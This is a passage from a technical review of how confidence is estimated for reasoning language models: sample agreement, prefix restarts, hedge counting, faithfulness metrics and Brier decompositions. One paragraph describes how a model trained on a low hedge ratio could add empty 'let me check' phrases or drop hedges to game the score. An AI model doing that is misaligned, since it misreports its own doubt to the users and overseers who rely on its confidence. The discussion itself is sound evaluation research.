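The share also depends on the sampling settings. At a temperature of zero, a model in principle repeats the same answer every time, so agreement is 1 for every question. Higher temperatures make the answers vary more. Del and colleagues followed each developer's advice and used a temperature of 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.6 for the other two models, so a share of 0.8 may not mean the same thing for all three.

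Moderate changes to the temperature or to how answers are grouped may matter little. Zollo and colleagues found no significant difference when they varied the temperature of the repeated attempts from 0.5 to 0.9, or when they replaced grouping by meaning with plain text matching on question-answering tasks. They tested a calibration method built on agreement, so their results don't rule out larger effects on the raw shares.

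Matching errors can still distort the count. If the parser treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, measured agreement falls even though the answers are equal. Before Althoubi removed responses that the grader couldn't map to an option, one model appeared to give 20 different answers on a benchmark with four options.

The most obvious drawback is the extra compute, but stopping once the answers agree saves some of it. In a simulation on Ding's data, this used 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, with the same error rate.

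Zollo and colleagues sample repeatedly only during calibration. For each unlabelled calibration question, they draw two answers and record whether the answers match. They then fit a rising step function that predicts a match from a score available in a single run, such as average token probability. One comparison gives a very noisy estimate of how often a question's answers agree, but the average over many questions with similar scores is accurate. After calibration, the model answers each new question once, and the function converts its score into a predicted share of agreeing answers.

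They tested this on nine reasoning models and five datasets and report substantially better calibration with respect to correctness. However, their mathematical guarantee covers only how well the predicted confidence matches agreement across attempts. If the model repeatedly makes the same mistake, the predicted confidence will also be high.

### Restarting from a partial trace

Restarting the model partway through a trace takes less compute than generating a whole new trace. Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, cut each trace after 75% of its tokens, let the model write a new ending, and check whether it reaches the same answer. If the new ending is about as long as the old one, this adds roughly a quarter to the number of tokens generated per trace.

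They tested five reasoning models on one science and three mathematics benchmarks, using problems that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, right answers were reproduced more often than wrong ones. On FrontierScience-Olympiad, the hardest benchmark for most of the models, GPT-OSS-120B reproduced 66.0% of its right answers and 22.3% of its wrong ones. On AIME 2025 the figures were 95.5% and 61.7%. In many wrong traces, then, the answer is still not settled three quarters of the way through.

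In the vote, an answer that comes back gets a weight of 1. If the two endings disagree, each answer gets a smaller weight, which is 1/8 in the strictest version. Iwase and colleagues show why this can rescue a right answer that is in the minority. Let r_C and r_W be the rates at which right and wrong answers come back. With two possible answers and very many traces, the weighted vote picks the right one if its share exceeds

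r_W / (r_C + r_W)

A plain vote requires more than 0.5. With the FrontierScience rates, the threshold would be 0.25, although those rates are averages and the rates for individual problems can differ greatly.

Prefix consistency separated right from wrong attempts at the same problem with a higher AUROC than DeepConf, P(True), stated confidence and other measures in 15 of 20 combinations. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.80. The five exceptions all involved GPT-OSS-120B or Nemotron2-9B. The weighted vote matched the accuracy of a large plain vote with a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. It needed more tokens than a plain vote for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where single attempts were already right 90% of the time.

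The main comparison omits trace length, which matched or outperformed DeepConf in Mallappa's audit. With one restart per trace, an attempt's own answer can score only 0.5 or 1, so the score can help choose between attempts but is a very coarse measure of confidence.

Letting the model finish after the cut is important. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) examines a different shortcut, which repeatedly interrupts a trace to force an immediate answer and stops when successive answers agree. Two annotators reviewed 134 cases in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave the same wrong answer repeatedly on MATH-500. The model had settled on that answer in only 24.6% of cases. In 56.7% it had not converged on any answer, and the other 18.7% were artefacts of the answer format. Agreement between forced answers can therefore reflect a placeholder that the model would have dropped if allowed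 to continue.

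## Doubts voiced in the trace that the final answer does not show

Suppose a model has to count the days from 3 March to 20 May. Its trace and answer might read:

> March has 31 days, so maybe 28 are left. April adds 30, and May probably adds 20. That makes 78. Perhaps 3 March counts too? Let me check a shorter stretch. From 3 March to 5 March is 2 days, so it doesn't. Answer: 78. Confidence: 95%.

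The trace contains three hedges ("maybe", "probably" and "perhaps") and one check. A user who sees only the answer and the 95% confidence does not see any of these.

The mismatch has three possible explanations. The model may have resolved its doubt, as it did when it tested whether the first day counts, and then 95% is reasonable. It may have dropped a doubt without resolving it, since it never returns to "maybe 28", and then 95% may be too high. Or the words may never have reflected doubt, since subtracting 3 from 31 is easy and "maybe" could be a habit of phrasing from training.

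These explanations lead to different predictions. If models resolve their doubts, hedges in a finished trace should only weakly predict whether the answer is wrong. If models drop their doubts unresolved, traces with many unanswered hedges should end in wrong answers more often than the stated confidence implies. If hedging is only a verbal habit, it should be unrelated to correctness and to any internal measure of confidence.

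### Counting hedges against checks

Pandey and colleagues built their SelfDoubt method on the hedge-to-verify ratio:

HVR = h / (v + 1)

Here h is the number of hedges in the trace and v is the number of phrases that signal a check. Adding 1 avoids division by zero. The example has a ratio of 3 / (1 + 1) = 1.5, and a higher ratio means more unresolved doubt.

They chose which words to count by asking four language models for words that express doubt and words that describe checking. They kept the words that most runs and most models agreed on, then narrowed these to the ten most typical of each kind, such as "maybe" and "perhaps" for doubt and "check" and "verifying" for checking. Because each model has its own vocabulary, they then added phrases of up to three words from 90 unlabelled traces per model. Each phrase had to occur in at least nine of these traces and be clearly closer in meaning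 to one list than to the other.

Pandey and colleagues set the cut-offs for "clearly closer" separately for each model after inspecting the data, although they describe the method as needing no manual curation. When they scaled the cut-offs from half to one and a half times the chosen values, the AUROC of the ratio varied by 12.6 percentage points.

The seven models answered questions from GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the reasoning tasks in Big-Bench Hard. The table shows how often each model wrote a trace without hedges and how often the answers that followed such traces were right.

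| Model | Traces without hedges | Accuracy of those traces |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4.3% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 9.7% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.2% | 96.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 25.7% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (summaries) | 53.3% | 98.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (summaries) | 50.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (summaries) | 0.9% | 57.1% |
| All | 25.4% | 96.1% |

Accuracy over all 5,455 responses was about 80.5%, which implies about 75% for traces with at least one hedge. That is about 20 points lower than for traces with no hedges, so the hedges are unlikely to be just habit.

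The ratio on its own had an average AUROC of 0.751, about the same as stated confidence. A score combining the two reached 0.790 and beat stated confidence alone in 16 of 21 combinations of model and benchmark. The hedges therefore contain information about errors that stated confidence does not, which is consistent with models sometimes leaving their doubts out of the final answer.

The length of the trace may also provide some of that information. Combining length with stated confidence gave an average AUROC of 0.775, which was not statistically significantly different from SelfDoubt's. SelfDoubt's lead was clearer for the four models with full traces (0.798 against 0.766).

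The ratio also doesn't depend on which doubt a check addresses. In the example, the check settles only whether 3 March counts, but it lowers the contribution of all three hedges. Thirty hedges and 19 checks would also give 1.5, and a trace without hedges scores 0 however many checks it contains. Pandey and colleagues don't compare the ratio with a plain count of hedges, so it is unclear how much counting the checks helps.

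### How far the 96% can be trusted

Of the 1,384 answers without hedges, 54 were graded as wrong. Pandey and colleagues re-examined these and concluded that 30 came from faults in the grading or the answer key and 16 from ambiguous questions. That left eight real errors and raised the accuracy to 99.4%.

This correction can only raise the figure, because one annotator reviewed the 54 disagreements but none of the 1,330 answers marked right, some of which could be mistakes that matched a faulty key. The audit also left out the traces with hedges, which come from the same benchmarks and presumably contain similar labelling faults, so correcting those would raise their accuracy too. Pandey and colleagues present the audit as a secondary estimate and note that accuracy is 98.3% if all the ambiguous cases count as errors. The uncorrected 96.1% is the better figure to compare with other results.

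These answers may be right so often because the questions are easy, which would also explain why the traces are short and have no hedges. A system that only has to decide which answers to accept can still use this pattern, but the 96% may not carry over to harder questions, where traces without hedges could include more confident misconceptions. Pandey and colleagues report the 54 disagreements by benchmark, but not how many hedge-free traces each benchmark had, so readers can't calculate the accuracy on GPQA, which has the hardest questions.

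Mallappa's test of token scores suggests that one could settle this by sampling many traces for the same question and checking whether those without hedges are right more often. If they are not, the absence of hedges identifies easy questions but would not help choose between attempts at the same question.

### From a sum of z-scores to a probability

The combined SelfDoubt score adds two standardised values:

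s = −(HVR − m_H) / s_H + (V − m_V) / s_V

V is the stated confidence, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of each quantity over the 90 traces. If a model's ratios average 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and its stated confidence averages 0.90 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the example trace scores −1.0 + 0.5 = −0.5. For a model that hedges more, with an average ratio of 2.0, a standard deviation of 1.0 and the same stated-confidence figures, the same trace scores 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

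The scores −0.5 and 1.0 are not probabilities, so ECE and Brier score cannot be computed from them, and the AUROC of 0.79 measures only how well the score ranks answers. As with trace length, turning the score into a confidence number requires answers already marked right or wrong. This makes the method much less appealing, because it otherwise needs no labels.

Pandey and colleagues use the score to decide which answers to accept. They accept every answer whose trace has no hedges, unless the model produces too few such traces, and accept the rest if s is at least 0. This rule accepted 70.7% of answers, and 89.7% of those were right. An operator can apply the rule without labels but would need them to measure its accuracy on these or other questions.

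The pseudocode also conflicts with the formula above, because it subtracts the mean ratio from the negated ratio instead of adding it. Implementing the pseudocode as written lowers every score for a model by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged but makes a threshold of 0 much stricter.

### Other words that go with errors

Other researchers have found similar patterns with different word lists. *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026) examines the reasoning that models give when they classify classroom talk. Incorrect reasoning contained more tentative words, such as "might" and "could", and more words such as "think" and "believe", which the paper interprets partly as filler in place of a derivation. Causal words such as "therefore" and "because" were more common in correct reasoning. Pandey and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues in which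 hedges were associated with a relative drop in accuracy of up to 40%.

*TrigReason* (2026) pairs a small reasoning model with a large one and treats hesitation words in the small model's unfinished trace as a sign that it is stuck. The list of words comes from 960 traces that two small models wrote on AIME problems. A larger model picked out the steps that showed hesitation, and the researchers then manually selected only the frequent phrases that consistently conveyed it. The manual check matters because a word such as "maybe" can also introduce a suggestion, as in "maybe factorise first".

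Hedges in the final answer are a much weaker signal. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in a version with a key reference removed. Thinking was off or at its lowest setting, and the prompt did not ask the models to express confidence. They hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, but the wording separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.56.

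Even people don't always agree on what counts as a hedge. The two raters in that study initially reached only moderate agreement on verbal uncertainty (a Cohen's kappa of 0.498, where 1 is perfect agreement). After they reread the definitions and scored verbal uncertainty again, they agreed completely.

### Whether the words reflect an internal state

Hedges could predict errors because models write more hesitantly on hard questions, even if the hedges play no part in how the model reaches its answer. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* by cutting traces after every sentence and making the model answer immediately. They tested gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B on mathematics, logic and science questions, and looked for the "commitment boundary", the sentence that most raised the probability of the answer.

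Gemma reached this point after 13% to 23% of its tokens on average, depending on the benchmark, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. After that, the probability of the answer stayed high, although the models often kept hedging and rechecking. Scalena and colleagues conclude that this later text has little or no influence on the answer.

They also altered 20% of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025. The model kept its original answer in 95% of runs when the changes came after the boundary and in 61% when they came before it. However, when they changed numbers before the boundary, they also removed everything after it, so no later check could catch the altered numbers.

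An unchanged answer doesn't show that the later doubts were empty either. When a model resolves a doubt by confirming its answer, we would expect the answer's probability to stay the same. Forcing an answer also shares a weakness with answer-token confidence, which saturates once the trace has stated a conclusion. Scalena and colleagues excluded questions that a model could answer correctly without a trace, so their results may not hold for easy questions.

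In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) found stronger signs of a link between the words and an internal state. They sampled traces from three reasoning models with 32 billion parameters on five benchmarks. In 84% to 89% of the traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, but proposed it about five to nine times on average before stopping. A word such as "Wait" or "But" immediately followed at least half of the proposals before the last one, but only about 2% or fewer of the last proposals.

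Cheng and colleagues asked the models for their confidence after each proposal, then subtracted the average activations at low-confidence proposals from those at high-confidence ones to get a direction in the network's activations. Adding this direction right after a proposal lowered the probability of a backtracking word by 0.22 to 0.34, and subtracting it raised the probability by 0.36 to 0.42. Applying it throughout the trace also changed how confident the wording of the proposals sounded.

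Backtracking words and stated confidence therefore seem to share an internal cause, but the natural link between them is weak. The rank correlation between stated confidence and whether the model stopped at a proposal was only 0.15, although its maximum was about 0.59 because most proposals are not the last one. The experiment also does not test whether the shared internal state predicts correctness. Both studies are compatible with a model that keeps rechecking an answer while its internal confidence is low, even though the answer rarely changes.

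The choice of phrase seems to matter less than whether the model hedges at all. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models on 11 datasets. They measured a model's internal confidence in a sentence by how rarely its repeated responses contradicted that sentence, then averaged this confidence over the sentences containing each hedge phrase. Averages calculated on one dataset differed from the model's confidence by a mean of 0.08 to 0.16 on new questions from the same dataset, and 0.12 to 0.29 on other datasets.

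The order of the phrases looked fairly stable across datasets when "no hedge" counted as one of them. Without it, the average rank correlation between datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu and Cohan studied final responses, not traces, and told the models to use at most one hedge per sentence. Their result still fits the SelfDoubt data, where the clearest signal is the complete absence of hedges.

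### Comparing the wording with internal confidence

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, compared wording and internal confidence step by step. They split each trace at its blank lines, and a judge model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored how assertive each step sounds. This score, the decisiveness D, runs from 0 to 1. They also estimated the model's internal confidence C in each step and defined faithfulness as

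F = 1 − |D − C|

Faithfulness compares the confidence expressed in a step's wording with the model's internal confidence, not with its accuracy. If both confidences are 0.5, the step gets a faithfulness of 1, even if it is wrong.

Gani and colleagues estimated C in three ways on the same traces. The first rescales DeepConf's token scores to run from 0 to 1. The second, Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC), uses hidden states to select the tokens in a step that relate to the previous step, and averages their probabilities. It then adds 40% of this average to 60% of the running value from earlier steps. The third restarts the model just before a step, generates ten continuations of up to 200 tokens, and counts how many a small model judges consistent with the original step.

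On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very hard expert questions, QwQ-32B answered 11.2% correctly, and its traces had an average decisiveness of 0.545. The table gives the three estimates for HLE and for one trace, with a decisiveness of 0.565, from the same model on a legal question.

| Estimate of internal confidence | Confidence, HLE | Faithfulness, HLE | Confidence, legal trace | Faithfulness, legal trace |
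|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores | 0.607 | 0.742 | 0.676 | 0.870 |
| Resampled steps | 0.700 | 0.660 | 0.880 | 0.615 |
| RCC | 0.820 | 0.710 | 0.726 | 0.747 |

In the legal trace, the model writes that it is uncertain and that the missing details make its reading speculative, then settles on "No", which is correct. The hesitant wording matches the model's internal confidence well by some estimates and poorly by others. The ranking of the estimates also changes, with RCC highest on HLE and resampling highest for the legal trace.

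The HLE estimates are averages over steps, so comparing them with the accuracy of 11.2% does not show that the model is severely overconfident. A trace can contain many steps that are certain and correct before one mistake makes the answer wrong. Resampling also measures how predictable the next step is. On a story question about where a character would look for a logbook, QwQ-32B gave a wrong answer after three steps, with a resampling confidence of 1.0. A smaller DeepSeek model reached the right answer after 147 steps, with a confidence of 0.535.

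Gani and colleagues report faithfulness of about 0.65 to 0.8 for most settings. For comparison, two unrelated numbers drawn evenly from 0 to 1 differ by one third on average, which would score 0.67. Correlation is a better measure of whether wording and confidence move together. Across the steps of a trace, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.445 with the token scores but only 0.163 with resampling. Gani and colleagues attribute the closer match to token scores following the surface form of the text, so the agreement may partly come from measuring the same wording twice.

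The judge adds its own error, which was typically (root-mean-square) about 0.14 on short statements and 0.19 on longer ones when compared with human ratings. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected human ratings of 1,622 hedged answers on a scale from 0 to 100. GPT-5 with a similar scoring prompt was off by about 17 points, and a small model they trained for the task was off by about 7. They had already removed ratings far from the average, which makes the human scores look more uniform than they are. The average gap between wording and confidence on HLE was about 0.26 to 0.34, so the judge's error could account for a good part of it.

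The judge's prompt also includes worked examples that are a poor fit for reasoning traces. They score a question to the reader at 0.011 and the phrase "not enough information" at 1.0. A trace in which the model often asks itself "Is that right?" will probably score as hesitant, even if the model answers each question immediately.

### The constant behind the token scores

DeepConf's token scores have no upper limit, so Gani and colleagues divide them by 8 and cap the results at 1. They chose 8 because it suited the range of scores in their preliminary experiments. They acknowledge that the conversion may compress differences at the top of the range, but the choice of 8 also affects the rest of the scale.

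QwQ-32B's average of 0.607 on HLE is a raw score of about 4.9 divided by 8. Dividing by 9 would give about 0.54, which nearly equals the model's average decisiveness. Dividing by 7 would give about 0.69, and by 10 about 0.49. The model therefore sounds less sure than it is if the divisor is 7 or 8, and more sure if it is 10, and the data don't show which divisor is right. The claim that token scores give the highest faithfulness also depends on this choice. Rank correlations don't depend on it, except through the cut-off at 1.

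The constant would matter less if the researchers fitted it to known outcomes, for example so that steps with a rescaled score of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. Fitting it this way requires correctness labels for individual steps, which are much harder to obtain than labels for final answers.

Gani and colleagues also changed how they average faithfulness over a dataset. An earlier metric divided the confidence scale into equal-width bins and gave each bin the same weight. Reasoning models use only part of the scale, so many bins were empty or nearly empty. The new metric puts the same number of traces in each bin and weights each bin by how much of the scale it covers.

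Suppose half the traces have confidences from 0.60 to 0.80 and an average faithfulness of 0.6, while the other half have confidences from 0.80 to 0.85 and an average faithfulness of 0.9. The plain average of faithfulness is 0.75. The new metric gives (0.20 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.9) / 0.25 = 0.66, because the less faithful traces cover four times as much of the confidence scale.

This removes the empty bins and stops a model from scoring well just because most of its traces fall in one favourable part of the scale. It is weak at the ends of the scale, where one trace with unusually low confidence can stretch the lowest bin and give it much more weight. It also doesn't remove the dependence on the constant. Changing 8 to 10 shrinks all the bins in proportion, so their weights stay the same, but it still moves every confidence value relative to the wording.

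### When the provider summarises the trace

Hedge counts from summarised traces differ widely between providers. In the SelfDoubt table, more than half of the Claude and Grok summaries contained no hedges, compared with fewer than 1% of the Gemini summaries. The gap is more likely to come from how the companies write their summaries than from how often the models express doubt.

These differences also affect the main SelfDoubt result. Claude and Grok supplied 831 (60%) of the 1,384 traces without hedges, so the 96.1% is mostly based on summaries. The ratio's average AUROC was 0.767 for the four models with full traces and 0.729 for the three with summaries. On the summaries, SelfDoubt had a lower AUROC than the combination of length and stated confidence in six of nine comparisons.

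Fitting a dictionary to each model helps. With only the basic word lists, the AUROC of the ratio for Claude on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.834 to 0.700. But a fitted dictionary depends on the summariser's style as well as the model's. A provider can change the summariser without changing the model, and a user who kept accepting every hedge-free trace might not notice that the rule had become less accurate.

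### Whether training could separate hedges from doubt

Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested how changes in style affect their method. The ratio is easy to change without changing the reasoning. Adding "let me check" twice to the example, with no actual checking, lowers its ratio from 1.5 to 0.75. Deleting the three hedges lowers it to 0, and the rule would then accept the answer automatically. If a developer rewarded a model for a low ratio, training could favour such edits over better reasoning. Rewarding a confident tone or short traces could indirectly have the same effect.

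Gani and colleagues found evidence that training can change a model's wording far more than its internal estimates. They compared two ordinary models with versions fine-tuned on long traces from DeepSeek-R1. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA.

| Model | Decisiveness | RCC | Token scores | Median tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 0.804 | 0.841 | 0.739 | 800 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning version | 0.463 | 0.888 | 0.787 | 7,300 |
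| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 0.959 | 0.911 | 0.909 | 800 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning version | 0.584 | 0.925 | 0.822 | 8,100 |

Both models sounded much less sure after fine-tuning, and Gani and colleagues found more hesitation and self-questioning in their traces. Internal confidence rose slightly for Llama on both estimates. For Qwen it rose on one and fell by 0.09 on the other, far less than the 0.375 drop in decisiveness. The models may have learned to imitate the teacher's hesitant style without acquiring the doubts behind it. Some of the drop in decisiveness could also come from the judge giving questions low scores, since the new traces were roughly ten times as long and full of questions.

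When Gani and colleagues asked reasoning models to express their confidence faithfully in the trace, average faithfulness barely changed. Yoon and colleagues removed hedges from finished traces, and the model's stated confidence became less well calibrated on both factual datasets. Training that removes hedges might therefore affect the confidence a model states afterwards, as well as the style of its trace.

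In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026), the model instead writes a special marker in its trace when it is uncertain. A marker is easier to count than a hedge because it has no other use, and researchers can check directly how often it accompanies right and wrong answers. The marker can still appear when the answer is right or be missing when the answer is wrong.

In one of the examples printed there, the model is asked for the element with the symbol Te, discovered in 1782. It correctly answers tellurium and writes no marker, which counts as the desired outcome. But the missing marker does not reflect an error in the trace, where the model writes that Franz Müller found the element in copper ore from the Ural Mountains. He found it in gold ore from Transylvania.

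## Whether the readings agree, and which one separates right from wrong

Stated confidence, token probabilities, sample agreement and hedges often give different numbers for the same answer. They could all be imperfect estimates of one quantity, in which case a researcher could use whichever takes the least compute, or each could measure something different. ECE can't distinguish these possibilities, because two readings can have the same ECE even when only one of them helps find mistakes. Splitting the Brier score into parts shows which one does.

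### Splitting the Brier score

Allan Murphy worked out the split in 1973 for weather forecasts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (acc(b) − conf(b))²

resolution = Σ_b (n_b / N) × (acc(b) − ȳ)²

uncertainty = ȳ × (1 − ȳ)

Here ȳ is the overall accuracy, and the other symbols have the same meaning as in the formula for ECE. Reliability is a squared version of ECE, so a low value is good despite the name. Resolution is high when the confidence values sort answers into groups with very different success rates. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) interprets resolution as the information content of the forecasts. Uncertainty depends only on the accuracy, so changing the confidence values does not affect it.

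The table applies the split to the earlier example of 100 answers, 74 of them right.

| Confidence values | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.0070 | 0.0054 | 0.1924 | 0.1940 |
| 0.74 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.1924 | 0.1924 |
| Each original value halved | 0.1225 | 0.0054 | 0.1924 | 0.3095 |

The split explains why a model that always states its overall accuracy has a perfect ECE but no discrimination. All its answers fall into one bin, whose accuracy equals the stated confidence, so its reliability error and resolution are both zero and its Brier score equals the uncertainty. The constant is a useful benchmark because a reading has a lower Brier score only if its resolution is larger than its reliability error, which isn't true of the original model in the example. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the underlying problem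 as ECE not being a proper scoring rule, meaning that predictors other than the true probabilities can also minimise it.

The halved values have a large reliability error but the same resolution as the originals. Anyone with some labelled answers could correct the error by doubling them. Poor resolution is harder to repair, because rescaling can't separate answers to which the model gave the same number. Training can also improve one without the other. Wang and colleagues saw ECE fall during RLCR training while AUROC stayed flat.

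Resolution doesn't measure whether higher confidence goes with right answers or wrong ones. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a model with confidence 0 in every right answer and 1 in every wrong one. Its resolution is the highest possible, but its reliability error is 1 and its AUROC would be 0.

### Three readings of five small models

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, used this split to compare stated confidence, a hidden-state probe and sample agreement. They fixed their hypotheses and pass rules before running the experiments. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on six sets of 500 questions. Three sets were factual (PopQA questions on popular subjects, PopQA questions on obscure subjects, and SimpleQA) and three were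 mathematical (GSM8K, easy MATH problems and hard MATH problems). They measured agreement across ten answers per question.

A probe is usually a logistic regression on the hidden state h, the list of activations at one layer and one token:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Ghosh and colleagues took h from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They trained the probe to predict whether the model's ten sampled answers would disagree more than usual, without using any information about which answers were right. Some correlation between the probe's reading and sample agreement is therefore built in.

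The probes also may not show much about the models' internal knowledge. Ghosh and colleagues designed a follow-up analysis after a coarser pre-registered test gave a fragile result. In it, the probes passed an AUROC of 0.65 at about 7% of the network's depth on factual questions and 28% on mathematics. But in 9 of the 11 factual cases, a simple classifier given only the words of the question did at least as well as the probe at that depth.

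### The same model, asked in three formats

Before comparing stated confidence with other measures, Ghosh and colleagues checked whether it was consistent across three formats: an integer from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and a choice between answering and passing. A right answer earned one point, a wrong one lost two, and a pass scored zero. They required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of formats.

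| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Integer and label | 0.126 |
| Integer and answer-or-pass | −0.069 |
| Label and answer-or-pass | 0.247 |

These are very low, partly because the integers hardly varied. The models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, and a reading that is nearly constant can't correlate strongly with anything. A compressed scale doesn't explain the passes, though. At 90% confidence, the expected score from answering is 0.9 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.7 points, and it is positive whenever confidence is above two thirds. The models still passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated 90 or more.

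Kumaran (2026), cited in Xi and colleagues' study of reasoning models, found that stated confidence predicts whether a model will submit an answer much better than whether the answer is right. In the Qwen2.5 models, confidence stated as an integer predicted neither well, so the link between stated confidence and submission may depend on the model or on the wording of the question.

There is less evidence for reasoning models. Yoon and colleagues' results show that ECE can change a lot with the answer format. Del and colleagues tried six prompts on three reasoning models, all with a scale from 1 to 100. With three of the prompts, the model gave its confidence along with its answer. With the other three, a second pass read the trace and judged it. Average AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.74 on mathematics and from 0.72 to 0.77 on other STEM subjects, and a judge told to look for hedges did worst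 in every domain. These results don't show whether the prompts agree, because two prompts with the same AUROC can still give very different confidence to the same answer.

### Stated confidence against agreement on 842 questions

Ghosh and colleagues predicted that agreement would have the lowest ECE, followed by the probe and then stated confidence. The prediction failed. When each reading was scored on every test question that had it, the three ECEs were 0.043, 0.037 and 0.036, too close to tell apart. They then compared the readings on only the 842 test questions that had all three, of which the models answered 28.15% correctly. Stated confidence here is the five-label version. The last row of the table is the constant benchmark.

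| Reading | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.0017 | 0.0316 | 0.1713 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.0022 | 0.0515 | 0.1524 |
| Sample agreement | 0.070 | 0.0081 | 0.0637 | 0.1465 |
| 0.2815 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2023 |

The figures are consistent with each other. Uncertainty is 0.2815 × 0.7185 = 0.2023. Adding up the parts gives Brier scores of 0.1724, 0.1529 and 0.1466, within about 0.001 of the reported values. The small gaps arise because the parts use bin averages, while the Brier score uses each answer's own confidence, as *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for forecasting systems, also notes. (The ECE column uses 15 bins and the other parts 10, and the choice matters most for the probe, whose ECE falls to 0.034 with 10 bins.)

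Stated confidence is the best reading by ECE, and agreement is the worst. The order reverses by Brier score because agreement has twice the resolution. Agreement's extra reliability error adds 0.006 to its Brier score, but its extra resolution subtracts 0.032.

The low ECE of stated confidence should be credited to later processing rather than to the models. Ghosh and colleagues mapped the five labels to fixed probabilities, then calibrated the result separately for each combination of model and question set, using held-out labelled questions. After this step, stated confidence never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten combinations. If the models were right on about 28% of questions and gave at least 90 in 87% of their replies, the ECE of the raw integers would have been above 0.5.

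Calibrating each combination separately also adds resolution that doesn't come from the reading. Suppose the models are right on 10% of questions in half the data and 46% in the other half, with each half drawn from different question sets. A reading with no information about individual answers would be calibrated to 0.10 on the first half and 0.46 on the second. The pooled resolution would be 0.18² = 0.032, slightly more than stated confidence achieved. The resolution of stated confidence within a question set could therefore be close to zero, and the advantage of agreement may be larger than a factor of two. An AUROC within each set would have settled this.

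Calibration also raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe score over all the test data, from 0.086 to 0.83. Ghosh and colleagues attribute most of the rise to differences in difficulty between the sets, but the calibrated figure alone would suggest that the readings agree.

None of these models reasons at length before answering, and all belong to one family. The 842 questions come from only 10 of the 30 combinations, partly because the 7B base model used only two of the five labels and had to be left out. The result is good evidence that ECE and resolution can rank readings in opposite orders, but weak evidence about which reading is best for a reasoning model.

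### A matched comparison on reasoning models

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, scored several readings on two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B. They drew ten traces for each of 1,000 questions from four factual benchmarks. Their probe reads the hidden state between the end of the trace and the start of the answer. They trained it to predict correctness, using 10,000 TriviaQA questions. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and averaged over the other three benchmarks (EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA), which the probe was not trained on.

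| Reading | ECE, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Brier, TriviaQA | ECE, other | AUROC, other | Brier, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 | 0.542 | 0.715 | 0.468 |
| Stated confidence, rescaled | 0.013 | 0.825 | 0.128 | 0.274 | 0.714 | 0.236 |
| Answer-token confidence | 0.251 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.695 | 0.586 | 0.686 |
| Probe | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.814 | 0.117 |

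The second row is the closest parallel to the Qwen2.5 experiment. Xi and colleagues fitted an increasing function to labeled TriviaQA answers and applied it to the stated confidence. On TriviaQA, this lowered the ECE to the probe's level, but the AUROC didn't change and the Brier score was still clearly worse than the probe's. On the other benchmarks, the ECE with the same function was 0.274. The probe also learned from TriviaQA labels, so access to labels alone doesn't explain its better results there.

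On TriviaQA, the probe was better calibrated than stated confidence, with a reliability error of 0.001 against 0.052. It also separated right answers from wrong ones better, with a resolution of 0.116 against 0.059. On SimpleQA, where Qwen3-14B answered only 6.6% of questions correctly, neither reading had a resolution above 0.004. The probe's Brier score of 0.076 was far better than the 0.532 of stated confidence, but giving every answer a confidence of 0.066 would have scored 0.062, better than either.

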